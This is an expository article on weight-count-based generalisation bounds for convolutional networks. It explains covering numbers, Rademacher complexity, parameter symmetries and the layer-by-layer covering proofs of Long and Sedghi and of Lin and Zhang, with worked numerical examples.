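# Generalisation bounds for convolutional networks from weight counts, covering numbers and chaining

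## What a generalisation bound for a convolutional network has to control

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. One type of bound for convolutional networks, the layered models long standard in image recognition, depends on the number of trainable weights. If a network has W weights and learned from n examples, the gap is at most about √(W log B / n), where B measures how strongly a change in the weights can change the network's outputs. The bound holds at once for every setting of the weights in an allowed region, whichever one training reaches. Its proof replaces the infinite family of networks with a finite list of representatives, and the length of the shortest such list is the family's covering number.

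### Loss, gap and margin

The setting is that of supervised learning. An unknown probability distribution generates labelled examples z = (x, y), where x might be a photograph and y the name of the object in it. The training sample S consists of n independent draws z₁, …, zₙ. Independence is an idealisation, and Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, concede that real data sets typically violate it. A loss function assigns to a network f and an example z a penalty between 0 and 1. Write L(f) for the expected loss on a new example and L̂(f) for the average loss on the training sample. The generalisation gap is

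gap(f) = L(f) − L̂(f).

The quantity of interest is L(f), but only L̂(f) can be computed from the training data, so an upper bound on the gap L(f) − L̂(f) is useful. Some authors bound the absolute value of the difference, but the one-sided bound is enough here because a network that does better on new data than in training is not a problem. A classifier that gives the same answer to every photograph is useless but has a gap near zero, so a small gap does not show that a network is good.

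For classification the obvious penalty is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It has an awkward jump. When two classes have nearly equal scores, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip the answer and move the loss from 0 to 1, which ruins any argument that approximates one network by a similar one. The usual remedy uses the margin m, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The ramp loss with parameter λ is

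- 1 if m ≤ 0,
- 1 − λm if 0 < m < 1/λ,
- 0 if m ≥ 1/λ.

With λ = 10, a margin of 0.05 costs 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 or more costs nothing. The parameter λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss: if the margin moves by t, the loss moves by at most λt. (In a network with several output scores the margin can move up to twice as far as the vector of scores does, which costs at most a factor of two.)

A misclassified example has a margin of zero or less, and so a ramp loss of exactly 1. The ramp loss is therefore at least as large as the zero-one loss on every example, and the same order holds between their averages:

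probability of error ≤ expected ramp loss = training ramp loss + gap(f).

The training ramp loss is in turn at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below 1/λ. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) starts from an inequality of this kind. A large λ lowers the loss on examples with small positive margins, which brings the training ramp loss close to the plain training error, but it also makes the loss steeper and therefore harder to control.

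### Why one function at a time is too little

Suppose that someone settles on f before drawing the sample. The n losses are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean L(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its mean, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

gap(f) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.006, regardless of the network's size. This is why a held-out test set works so well. The test examples did not influence the choice of network, so the network is a fixed function relative to them.

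The trained classifier f depends on the training examples. The training procedure picked f because its losses on those examples were low, so they are no longer a fair sample of its losses in general. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so that every classifier has an expected error of 50%, and 1,024 classifiers answer by their own coin tosses, made in advance. With ten training examples with distinct inputs, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01 puts the gap for any one classifier below 0.48 with probability at least 99%. This is correct, since the chance that this classifier gets all ten labels right, for a gap of 0.5, is about one in a thousand. But the chance that at least one of the 1,024 gets all ten right is 63%. When that happens, a procedure that selects the best performer returns a classifier with no training errors, though its expected error is still 50%. Hoeffding's inequality holds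 for each classifier separately, but the samples on which the gap exceeds 0.48 differ from one classifier to the next, and together they make up most of the possible samples.

Uniform convergence repairs this by controlling the worst gap in a whole class. Fix a class F of functions before seeing the data, large enough to contain whatever training might return. Then the trained network f̂ satisfies

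L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + sup over f in F of [L(f) − L̂(f)].

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, rightly call this inequality trivial; the difficulty is in bounding the supremum. A uniform convergence bound does so with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. If F has only N members, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with failure probability δ/N, and the bound becomes √((log N + log(1/δ)) / 2n). In the coin-tossing case this is 0.76, which is consistent with the gap of 0.5. Choosing among N functions therefore adds log N to the numerator. A class of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, so the bound needs another measure of size in place of log N.

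Petersen and Zech require such a bound to hold with the same right-hand side for every data distribution. This is reasonable even though a lopsided distribution can leave some kinds of input almost absent from the sample. Those inputs are just as rare among new examples, so mistakes on them add little to the expected loss.

Uniform convergence is sufficient for a small gap but generally stronger than necessary, because the supremum ranges over every function in F, including ones that no training run would return. Ebtekar and colleagues note that, for binary classification, a class is uniformly learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. In multiclass classification and high-dimensional regression, however, learning succeeds in some constructions where uniform convergence fails.

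### Rademacher complexity

One measure of size that works for infinite classes is the ability to match noise. Attach to each training example an independent random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. Let G be the class of loss functions g that arise from the networks in F, so that g(z) is the loss of one network on the example z. The Rademacher complexity of G on the sample is

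R(G) = average over the signs of [ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes R(G) as the ability of a class to interpolate a random sign pattern. If G has a single member, the signs cancel on average and R(G) = 0. At the other extreme, if G contains every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, then for any signs some g has loss 1 wherever the sign is positive and loss 0 elsewhere. Half the signs are positive on average, so R(G) = 1/2. Large networks come close to this extreme because they can fit randomly assigned labels.

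With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

gap(f) ≤ 2R(G) + 3√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Bartlett and colleagues use this form. The proof uses symmetrisation, which replaces the expected loss with the average over a second, imaginary sample. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample leaves the probabilities unchanged, so random signs can be inserted, and each of the two samples contributes one R(G). *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) carries out the argument in the proof-checking language Lean, for a version with the absolute gap, the complexity averaged over samples, and a slightly different confidence term. The confidence term is small for any sample of realistic size, so R(G) is the term that remains to be controlled.

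Two facts about R(G) matter for networks. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, the complexity of the ramp losses is at most λ times the complexity of the margins, and in this sense a steep loss is harder to control. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class also leaves its complexity unchanged, as Ebtekar and colleagues stress. Complexity therefore depends on how spread out the functions are, and a tight cluster around a complicated function is as easy to handle as a tight cluster around zero. This fits the approach in Long and Sedghi's *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values instead of how large they are.

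### A convolutional layer as a matrix

The spread of a class of networks comes from how freely their weights can vary, and convolution severely restricts that freedom. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers, called channels (a colour photograph has three), and outputs another stack. Each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs in a small k by k window across all input channels. The weights are the same at every window position, which is called weight sharing. A fixed nonlinear function usually follows, but the weighted sums themselves form a linear map, which can be written as a matrix.

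Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, work out a small case. Take a 2 by 2 filter with weights a, b in its top row and c, d in its bottom row, and slide it over an image with 3 rows and 4 columns. It fits in six positions. Flatten the image row by row into a list of 12 numbers, and the layer becomes this 6 by 12 matrix:

```
a  b  0  0  c  d  0  0  0  0  0  0
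0  a  b  0  0  c  d  0  0  0  0  0
0  0  a  b  0  0  c  d  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  a  b  0  0  c  d  0  0
0  0  0  0  0  a  b  0  0  c  d  0
0  0  0  0  0  0  a  b  0  0  c  d
```

Of the 72 entries, 48 are always zero. The other 24 are six copies each of a, b, c and d, so training can adjust only 4 distinct values. A fully connected layer, with a separate weight for every pair of input and output, would have 72. A larger image would make the matrix larger but not change the number of adjustable values in it.

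A convolutional layer with k by k windows has k² × (input channels) × (output channels) distinct weights. For example, a layer with 3 by 3 windows, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 73,728. If the inputs and outputs are both 32 by 32 grids, a fully connected layer between them would need about 8.6 billion. The weight count W of a network is the total number of distinct weights in all its layers, with each shared weight counted once.

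The operator norm of a layer measures how strongly it acts, which is separate from how many weights it has. It is the largest factor by which the layer's linear map can stretch an input, where the length of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It equals the largest singular value of the map's matrix. Since each weight acts at every position, the operator norm can exceed the length of the filter. For example, a 2 by 2 filter whose four weights all equal 0.5 has length 1 as a list of numbers. If its windows wrap around at the edges of the image, its operator norm is 2, and it reaches this maximum on an image of constant brightness, which it makes twice as bright. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows how to compute every singular value of a wrap-around convolution exactly from Fourier transforms of the filters, in two lines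 of code.

The operator norm bounds how much a change in a layer's weights can change its output. If training changes the layer's matrix by a matrix of operator norm 0.1, then the layer's output on any given input moves by at most a tenth of that input's length. Any argument that replaces one network with a nearby one relies on a bound of this kind.

### Bounds above the largest possible loss

A network is overparameterised if it has more trainable weights than training examples. Such a network can usually fit the training set exactly. A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible loss. For example, if losses lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 3 on the expected loss holds for every network, whether or not it has been trained.

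A bound based on the weight count can be too large to be informative when a network is overparameterised. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports on a convolutional network with 4,203,522 parameters, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. Its error was 0.08% on the training images and 0.82% on new ones, a gap of 0.74 percentage points. The ratio W/n is about 70, and its square root is 8.4. Even if log B and every constant in the bound were equal to 1, the bound would allow a gap of 840%, more than a thousand times the observed one. Other methods can be just as uninformative. For the same network, a classical PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of a randomly perturbed network, was 946.8%.

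The 840% figure is only an illustration, because the theorems leave their constants unspecified. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) lists Long and Sedghi's bound among those that cannot be computed for this reason. The dependence on W is a problem whatever the constants are. When Long and Sedghi widened a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the gap between training and test error stayed almost flat as W grew, whereas a bound proportional to √W would have risen, all else equal.

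None of this contradicts the theorems, since an upper bound far above the true value is still correct. Petersen and Zech point out that such bounds do not prove learning in the overparameterised regime impossible or even impractical. Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from the looseness. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, hold that any uniform bound over a class chosen independently of the data must be vacuous in deep learning. Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear whether uniform convergence can explain how practical networks generalise, and cite results on both sides. The dispute is hard to judge without knowing what a bound based on the number of weights guarantees, and which steps in its derivation make it so much larger than the gaps observed in trained networks.

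## Covering numbers and the logarithm of 1/epsilon

Changing the ninth decimal place of one weight hardly alters a network's outputs, so most networks in a class are nearly identical to others in it. If an error of ε is tolerable, a finite list of representative networks can therefore replace the infinite class, and the logarithm of the list's length can replace log N in the bound for finite classes.

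Let G be a set of functions and let ρ(f, g) be the distance between functions f and g. An ε-cover of G is a finite list of functions such that every member of G lies within ε of at least one function on the list. The covering number N(G, ε) is the length of the shortest ε-cover or, equivalently, the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain G. The metric entropy is its natural logarithm, log N(G, ε). The base-2 logarithm, rounded up, is the number of bits needed to identify one function on the shortest list.

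Petersen and Zech's definition allows the representatives to lie outside G, whereas the one in Ou and Bölcskei's *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) requires them to be members. The choice matters little, because replacing each outside representative with a member of G within ε of it gives a list of the same length that covers G at radius 2ε.

### Two distances between functions

The covering number depends on the distance, and two distances are in common use. One is the largest difference over all possible inputs,

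ρ_max(f, g) = sup over z of |f(z) − g(z)|,

where z ranges over a bounded set, such as all images whose list of pixel values has length at most 1. The other is the root-mean-square difference on the training sample,

ρ_S(f, g) = √( (1/n) Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² ).

Suppose two loss functions agree on 99 of 100 training examples and differ by 1 on the last. Their distance on the sample is 0.1, but their largest difference is 1. If they instead differed only on images outside the sample, their distance on the sample would be zero.

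The root-mean-square difference never exceeds the largest difference, so an ε-cover for ρ_max is also an ε-cover for ρ_S. The same is true of averages over any other distribution of inputs, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Covering a class in the largest difference therefore takes more representatives but gives a stronger guarantee. Adversarial training requires this guarantee because it penalises a network for its worst loss on slightly altered images, and two functions that agree on the sample can disagree on those images.

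On the sample, the covering number has an upper limit that does not depend on the network. A function with values between 0 and 1 produces n numbers on the sample, and each is within ε of one of ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ evenly spaced values. So ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ⁿ representatives are enough, or 5ⁿ for ε = 0.1. This limit is of little use in a generalisation bound, which divides the entropy by n, because the resulting log⌈1/(2ε)⌉ does not shrink as the sample grows. Long and Sedghi measure distance by the largest difference over all inputs, and the covering numbers below use the same distance unless the text mentions the sample.

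### The volume argument

Counting the balls in a cover directly is awkward because they overlap. It is easier to count points that keep their distance from one another. An ε-packing of a set is a collection of its points in which every two are more than ε apart, and the packing number M(ε) is the size of the largest one. Covering and packing numbers control each other:

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest ε-packing is also an ε-cover. If some point of the set were more than ε from every point in the packing, it could be added to the packing, which would then not have been the largest. The left-hand inequality holds because two points more than 2ε apart cannot lie in the same ball of radius ε. Ou and Bölcskei use this inequality to prove lower bounds on covering numbers.

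Now take a ball of radius κ in d dimensions, with ε ≤ κ, and an ε-packing of it with M points. Draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each point. These small balls do not overlap, since their centres are more than ε apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius κ + ε/2. Multiplying a radius by α multiplies the volume by α^d, so comparing volumes gives

M (ε/2)^d ≤ (κ + ε/2)^d, and hence M ≤ (1 + 2κ/ε)^d ≤ (3κ/ε)^d.

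A packing that is as large as possible is also a cover, so (3κ/ε)^d balls of radius ε are enough when ε is at most κ, and one ball is enough when ε is larger. Long and Sedghi give this proof for an arbitrary norm, which is useful because natural distances between convolutional layers come from operator norms, whose unit balls are neither round nor cubical.

In the plane, with κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the small discs have radius 0.05 and lie within a disc of radius 1.05. At most (1.05/0.05)² = 441 of them fit, so 441 discs of radius 0.1 cover the unit disc. The simpler formula gives a bound of 900. At least 100 discs of radius 0.1 are needed, because each has a hundredth of the unit disc's area. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples the simpler formula's bound to 3,600.

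Comparing volumes in the same way gives a lower bound of (κ/ε)^d in every dimension. The two bounds differ by a factor of 3^d, which grows exponentially with d but adds only d log 3, about 1.1d, to the entropy. For a cube, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, Petersen and Zech avoid this factor by placing the centres on a regular grid.

### From weights to functions

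A network's weights are a point in a space of d dimensions, so covering the weights is easy. To turn that cover into a cover of the functions, one needs to know how far the function can move when the weights do. Long and Sedghi define a class G as (B, d)-Lipschitz parameterised if there are a norm on d-dimensional space and a map φ from its unit ball onto G such that, for all θ and θ′ in the ball and every input z,

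|φ(θ)(z) − φ(θ′)(z)| ≤ B ‖θ − θ′‖.

Weight settings within ε/B of each other then give functions within ε of each other. Cover the unit ball with balls of radius ε/B, which takes at most (3B/ε)^d of them by the volume argument with κ = 1. The functions at their centres form an ε-cover of G. Therefore, for ε ≤ B,

N(G, ε) ≤ (3B/ε)^d and log N(G, ε) ≤ d log(3B/ε).

For example, let G contain the functions 5θz for inputs z between 0 and 1 and θ between −1 and 1, so that B = 5 and d = 1. For ε = 0.1 the formula gives 150 representatives, but 50 suffice, because the slopes run from −5 to 5 and each representative covers an interval of slopes of length 0.2.

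For a convolutional network, d is the weight count W, and B grows with how far the weights may move from their initial values. B can be huge in a deep network, but the entropy depends on B only through log B. If B doubles with every added layer, log B grows by about 0.7 per layer.

The entropy bound also depends only logarithmically on the precision ε. Halving ε adds d log 2 to the bound, whatever the value of ε. With d = 100,000 and B = 100, the bound is about 801,000 at ε = 0.1 and 870,000 at ε = 0.05. This increase corresponds to one more binary digit per weight in Ou and Bölcskei's construction, which covers fully connected networks by rounding every weight to a multiple of 2⁻ᵇ.

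A cleverer choice of representatives could not do much better. For fully connected networks of width w and depth L, with no weight larger than m in absolute value (m ≥ 1), Ou and Bölcskei prove that the entropy lies between two constant multiples of

w²L log( (w+1)^L m^L / ε ).

The lower bound holds for every ε below 1/2 when the width and depth are at least 60. Since w²L is roughly the number of weights, the logarithmic growth is a property of the networks and not a by-product of rounding.

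### Logarithmic and polynomial growth

Bounds based on the norms of the weight matrices usually have an entropy of the form A²/ε², where A depends on those norms. This entropy hardly depends on the number of weights, but it quadruples when ε is halved. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, lists Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's result as one of this kind.

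Which of the two is smaller depends on the scale. With A = 100, B = 100 and d = 100,000:

| ε | d log(3B/ε) | A²/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 640,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.113 | 788,000 | 783,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,030,000 | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1,260,000 | 10 billion |

The curves cross near ε = 0.113. In general they cross where ε = A / √(d log(3B/ε)), so the crossing moves to smaller ε as the number of weights d grows. With 10 million weights and the same A and B, it is near ε = 0.0098. The norm-based entropy bound is smaller when ε is above the crossing, and the weight-count bound is smaller when ε is below it.

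The comparison slightly understates the strength of the weight-count bound, because Bartlett and colleagues' covers use the distance on the sample, whereas the bound d log(3B/ε) holds for the largest difference and therefore also for the distance on the sample. If a class satisfies both bounds, its entropy in the sample distance is at most the smaller of the two at each scale.

### Many weight settings for one function

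The derivation counts weight settings, but different settings can give the same function. An extreme case is a chain of ten layers with one weight each and no nonlinearity, which computes w₁w₂…w₁₀x. If the weights and the input lie between −1 and 1, changing every weight by at most t changes the output by at most 10t, so the class is (10, 10)-Lipschitz parameterised. At ε = 0.1 the entropy bound is 10 log 300, or about 57. But the class contains only lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1. Ten representatives cover it, so its entropy is about 2.3, and the bound holds but is about 25 times too large.

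Practical convolutional networks have milder redundancies. Swapping two channels in a hidden layer, along with the next layer's weights on them, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with c channels has c! orderings. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer of c units, Shen keeps only the settings in which the biases, the constants added to each unit's weighted sum, are in descending order. These settings still produce every function in the class but occupy only 1/c! of the weight region's volume.

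Rescaling is a continuous redundancy in networks that use the ReLU nonlinearity, max(0, t). Multiplying t by a positive factor multiplies the ReLU's output by the same factor, so doubling the weights and bias that feed a channel and halving the weights applied to its output leaves the network's output unchanged. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so only whole channels can be rescaled, which gives one free factor per channel regardless of image size.

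Deng and colleagues calculate how much these redundancies reduce the covering number. Their bound applies to a ReLU network with W trainable weights, including biases, and H hidden channels that can be rescaled freely, whose channels have P possible orderings. If the weights stay within a fixed cube, the network's covering number is at most a constant times ε^−(W−H) / P. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, W − H. As a numerical check, they counted the independent directions in which small weight changes alter the outputs. In a convolutional network with 3,869 parameters and 44 hidden channels, this count was 3,825, which equals W − H, for all five random weight settings.

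The saving is small in large layers. In the earlier layer with 73,728 weights and 128 output channels, rescaling removes 128 dimensions, less than 0.2%. Accounting for the orderings of the output channels lowers the entropy by log 128!, or about 496, while halving ε raises it by about 51,000. The effect is substantial only in very small networks. With one hidden layer and a single input number, rescaling removes about a third of the dimensions.

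Even this saving may not fully carry over to Long and Sedghi's class, which contains only networks near given initial weights. Swapping two channels with different initial filters changes the weights a lot, so the reordered network can fall outside the class. Rescaling by a factor close to 1 avoids this problem because it changes the weights only slightly.

Other redundancies exist only in parts of the weight space. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several. A ReLU unit whose weighted sum is negative for every input always outputs zero, so small changes to its weights have no effect. Small changes to the weight between two units in consecutive layers also have no effect if the two are never active on the same input. In the paper's experiments with random initial weights, networks without any such hidden redundancy became rarer with depth and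 more common as width and input dimension grew together. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the number of directions in which the function can change depends on the weights.

Dead units make parts of the class simpler, but they do not lower the exponent of the covering number, because a cover has to represent every function in the class, including those of networks with no dead units. Deng and colleagues derive their lower bound from a small region of such networks. Its constant depends on the architecture and may be tiny, so the bound may take effect only at very small ε. At coarse scales, a convolutional class could still be much smaller than its weight count suggests.

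Exact redundancy is still unlikely to explain why the bounds are so loose, because the MNIST network described earlier would have to lose more than 98% of its dimensions before W/n fell below 1.

### VC dimension and box-counting dimension

The number d in a Lipschitz parameterisation depends on how the class is written down, and it can be larger than necessary, as in the example of the chain of ten weights. Two other quantities, also called dimensions, are properties of the class itself.

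The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the inputs, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. The VC dimension involves no scale ε or constant B, and it can be smaller or larger than d. The signs of the functions w₁w₂…w₁₀x have d = 10 but a VC dimension of 1, since the label of one nonzero input determines the labels of all the others. The signs of sin(θx), with θ any real number, have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

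The sine example is consistent with the entropy bound. If θ lies between −T and T and x between 0 and 1, the functions sin(θx) are (T, 1)-Lipschitz parameterised, with entropy at most log(3T/ε). For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is only 10.3. The infinite VC dimension comes from letting θ grow without limit and from taking signs, which turns a tiny change in the output into a jump. For ReLU networks of depth L with W unrestricted weights, Deng and colleagues cite an upper bound of order WL log W and a lower bound of order WL log(W/L) on the VC dimension, so the VC dimension can exceed the weight count by more than a factor of L.

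The box-counting dimension, also called the Minkowski dimension, is the limit of

log N(G, ε) / log(1/ε)

as ε goes to zero, when the limit exists. It need not be a whole number. For a (B, d)-Lipschitz parameterised class it is at most d. For the chain of ten weights it is 1, and for Deng and colleagues' ReLU networks it is W − H. Leroux and colleagues present a generalisation bound that contains the box-counting dimension of the region of allowed weights where the bounds here have d. If that region contains even a small ball, its dimension equals the full number of weights and nothing is gained.

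The box-counting dimension is a limit as ε → 0, so it also does not depend on B. If B = e⁵⁰, the entropy bound at ε = 0.01 is about 56d, twelve times the value of d log(1/ε). If the entropy grew like A²/ε², the dimension would be infinite, since 1/ε² eventually outgrows any multiple of log(1/ε). A Lipschitz-parameterised network with finitely many weights has a finite dimension, so a norm-based entropy bound of A²/ε² is far too large when ε is small enough.

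## Covering a convolutional network by counting each shared weight once

For a convolutional network, the entropy bound d log(3B/ε) depends on the dimension d of the weight space and the largest ratio B of the change in loss to the distance moved in that space. Long and Sedghi find both for the whole network at once, while Lin and Zhang cover each layer separately and then combine the covers. Both methods give an entropy bound of the weight count W times a logarithm, but they require different conditions on the network and treat image size differently.

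### Changing one layer

Long and Sedghi's basic network has L convolutional layers, each with k by k windows, c input channels and c output channels. A nonlinearity follows each convolution, and a fixed final layer of length 1 turns the result into a single score. The network therefore has W = Lk²c² trainable weights. The proof assumes that

- every input, as a list of pixel values, has length at most 1;
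- the initial matrix of every layer has operator norm 1;
- the nonlinearity never makes a signal longer and never moves two signals further apart, as is true of ReLU and tanh.

Mᵢ is the matrix of layer i, and βᵢ is the operator norm of its change from the initial matrix. The class consists of all networks whose distance from initialisation, β₁ + … + β_L, is at most β. The triangle inequality gives ‖Mᵢ‖ ≤ 1 + βᵢ.

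We can follow the same input through two networks in the class that differ only in layer j, where one has the matrix Mⱼ and the other has Mⱼ′.

1. Up to layer j the networks are identical. The input has length at most 1, and each layer stretches it by at most its operator norm, so the signal u that reaches layer j has length at most the product of ‖Mᵢ‖ over i < j.
2. Layer j turns u into Mⱼu in one network and Mⱼ′u in the other. These differ by at most ‖Mⱼ − Mⱼ′‖ times the length of u.
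3. After layer j the networks are identical again, and each later layer stretches the difference by at most its own operator norm.

The two scores therefore differ by at most

‖Mⱼ − Mⱼ′‖ × ∏ over i ≠ j of (1 + βᵢ).

Since 1 + t ≤ eᵗ, the product is at most exp(∑ᵢ βᵢ) ≤ e^β. A loss with Lipschitz constant λ then changes by at most λe^β ‖Mⱼ − Mⱼ′‖.

Suppose a network has ten layers and each has moved by 0.2, so that β = 2. If the fifth layer changes by a matrix of norm 0.01, the other nine layers can amplify the effect by at most 1.2⁹, or about 5.2, so the score moves by at most 0.052. Using the simpler factor e² gives a bound of 0.074. The simplification loses little when many layers share the total movement, but if a single layer accounts for all of it, the product is at most 1 + β = 3, less than half of e².

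### Replacing the layers one at a time

Two arbitrary networks in the class may differ in every layer. Long and Sedghi turn the first into the second by replacing one layer at a time and adding up the changes in the loss. The total is at most

λe^β × (‖M₁ − M₁′‖ + … + ‖M_L − M_L′‖).

The proof skips a detail. The replacement passes through hybrid networks, with some layers from one network and the rest from the other, and a hybrid can lie outside the class. Suppose there are four layers and β = 1, and that the first two layers have each moved by 0.5 in the first network and the last two have each moved by 0.5 in the second. If the replacement starts at the last layer, then when it reaches the third layer, the other three can all have norm 1.5. The amplification can then be 1.5³ = 3.375, which exceeds e¹ ≈ 2.718.

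The inequality still holds. To prove it, we can go from one network to the other along the straight line between their weights, in many small steps rather than one jump, replacing the layers one at a time within each step. Every point on the line belongs to the class because the class is a ball in weight space, and balls are convex. The hybrids within a step exceed β by at most the length of the step. As the steps shrink, this excess goes to zero, leaving the factor e^β.

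It remains to put the class in the form of a Lipschitz parameterisation, which starts from a unit ball. Let θ be a list of W numbers, arranged as filters, and measure its size by the sum of the layers' operator norms. Map each θ of size at most 1 to the loss of the network whose weights are the initial weights plus βθ. If θ moves by t, the weights move by βt and the loss by at most βλe^β t. The class of losses is therefore (B, d)-Lipschitz parameterised with

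B = βλe^β and d = W = Lk²c²,

and for ε ≤ B its entropy satisfies

log N(G, ε) ≤ W log(3βλe^β/ε) = W (β + log(3βλ/ε)).

The exponential in B has become a single term β. Doubling a network's distance from its initial weights, from β to 2β, increases the entropy bound by W(β + log 2), so the bound grows roughly linearly with distance.

The three steps for a single layer hold for any matrices, convolutional or not, and a network of dense layers with the same operator norms would have the same B. Weight sharing affects only the dimension of the space used in the volume argument. In each layer, k²c² numbers determine the whole matrix, however many entries it has, so that space has Lk²c² dimensions.

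### Relaxing the assumptions

B can be finite only if the length of the inputs is limited, because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output and any difference between two outputs. In a more general version of the result, Long and Sedghi allow inputs of length up to χ instead of 1, which multiplies B by χ. A colour photograph with 32 by 32 pixels and brightness values between 0 and 1 has length at most √3072, or about 55, so using such photographs without rescaling them adds about 4 to log B.

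The general version also allows initial operator norms up to 1 + ν, pooling (which summarises neighbouring values), and dense layers, whose weights are added to the count. The factor e^β becomes (1 + ν + β/L)^L, which is at most e^(β + νL). For ν = 0.1, the extra term νL is 1 with ten layers and 10 with 100 layers, so even a small excess over norm 1 matters in a very deep network.

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−t) satisfies only one of the two halves of the condition on the nonlinearity. It brings signals closer together, but it turns a signal of zeros into one with 0.5 in every entry. For a signal with 262,144 entries, as in the example further on, this increases the length from 0 to 256, so the bound on the length of u in the first step would fail.

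Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, rework the proof without any condition on the initial weights. They limit the operator norm of each layer i directly, to a number sᵢ, and obtain

B = λχ (s₁ × … × s_L)(s₁ + … + s_L).

This version applies to more networks, but it still needs control of the product of the operator norms, which the condition on the initial weights provided. For ten layers with norms up to 1.5, λ = 10 and χ = 1, their formula gives log B ≈ 9.1. Long and Sedghi's gives 8.9 for β = 5, the distance at which ten layers that start at norm 1 can each reach 1.5. The formula with the limits sᵢ does not include the distance from initialisation. Graf and colleagues consider it more natural to introduce this distance by using the fact that covering numbers, like Rademacher complexity, stay the same when every function in a class shifts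 by the same amount. The resulting bounds need no condition on the initial weights.

### Covering the outputs of one layer

Lin and Zhang measure distance on the training sample and begin with a single layer. The layer has c filters with r weights each, where r is k² times the number of input channels, and it applies every filter at m positions. The matrix Z contains the layer's inputs for all n training examples, and ‖Z‖ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weights of all the filters, taken as a single vector, have Euclidean norm at most a. The distance between two settings of the layer is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their outputs, over all positions, filters and examples. This distance equals √n times the root-mean-square distance on the sample.

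The idea is to cover the filters and see how well that covers the outputs. Suppose that each allowed set of filters has a representative within distance δ. A filter's output at one position is a weighted sum of the numbers in the window, so switching to the representative changes it by at most the length of the change in the filter times the length of the window's contents. Lin and Zhang bound the length of the window's contents by that of the entire input. Adding the squares over all m positions, all filters and all examples then shows that the outputs change by at most

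√m × δ × ‖Z‖.

To keep this below ε, choose δ = ε / (√m ‖Z‖). The filters form a list of cr numbers, and the volume argument in cr dimensions gives

log N ≤ cr log(1 + 2a√m ‖Z‖ / ε).

For a dense layer with d_in inputs, d_out outputs and a weight matrix of Frobenius norm at most a, the same reasoning gives

log N ≤ d_in d_out log(1 + 2a ‖Z‖ / ε).

The matrix of the convolution contains each weight up to m times, so its Frobenius norm can be as large as √m a. For a fair comparison, the dense matrix must be allowed an equally large norm. The two logarithms are then identical, and the ratio of the bounds is exactly cr / (d_in d_out). (Lin and Zhang print this ratio upside down but draw the right conclusion from it.) As in the first route, the only effect of weight sharing is to lower the exponent of the covering number.

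Lin and Zhang's bound on the window is loose, because a 3 by 3 window contains only a small part of a large image. With windows one pixel apart, each pixel lies in at most k² windows, so the squared lengths of all the windows add up to at most k²‖Z‖². Graf and colleagues use the same count for a different comparison. Using it here replaces √m with k. For 32 by 32 maps and 3 by 3 windows, √m is 32, so the change lowers the bound by log(32/3), or about 2.4, for every weight.

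Counting each shared weight once also works for sharing patterns other than convolution. Kumar and Deb (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Categorical Markov Random Fields via Discrete Diffusions*, study networks that learn to generate sequences of symbols. They describe weight sharing as a map that copies a short list of trainable numbers into every position where the network uses a weight. For a single filter, the list has r numbers and the network has mr positions. A recurrent network fits the same description because it applies the same weights at every time step.

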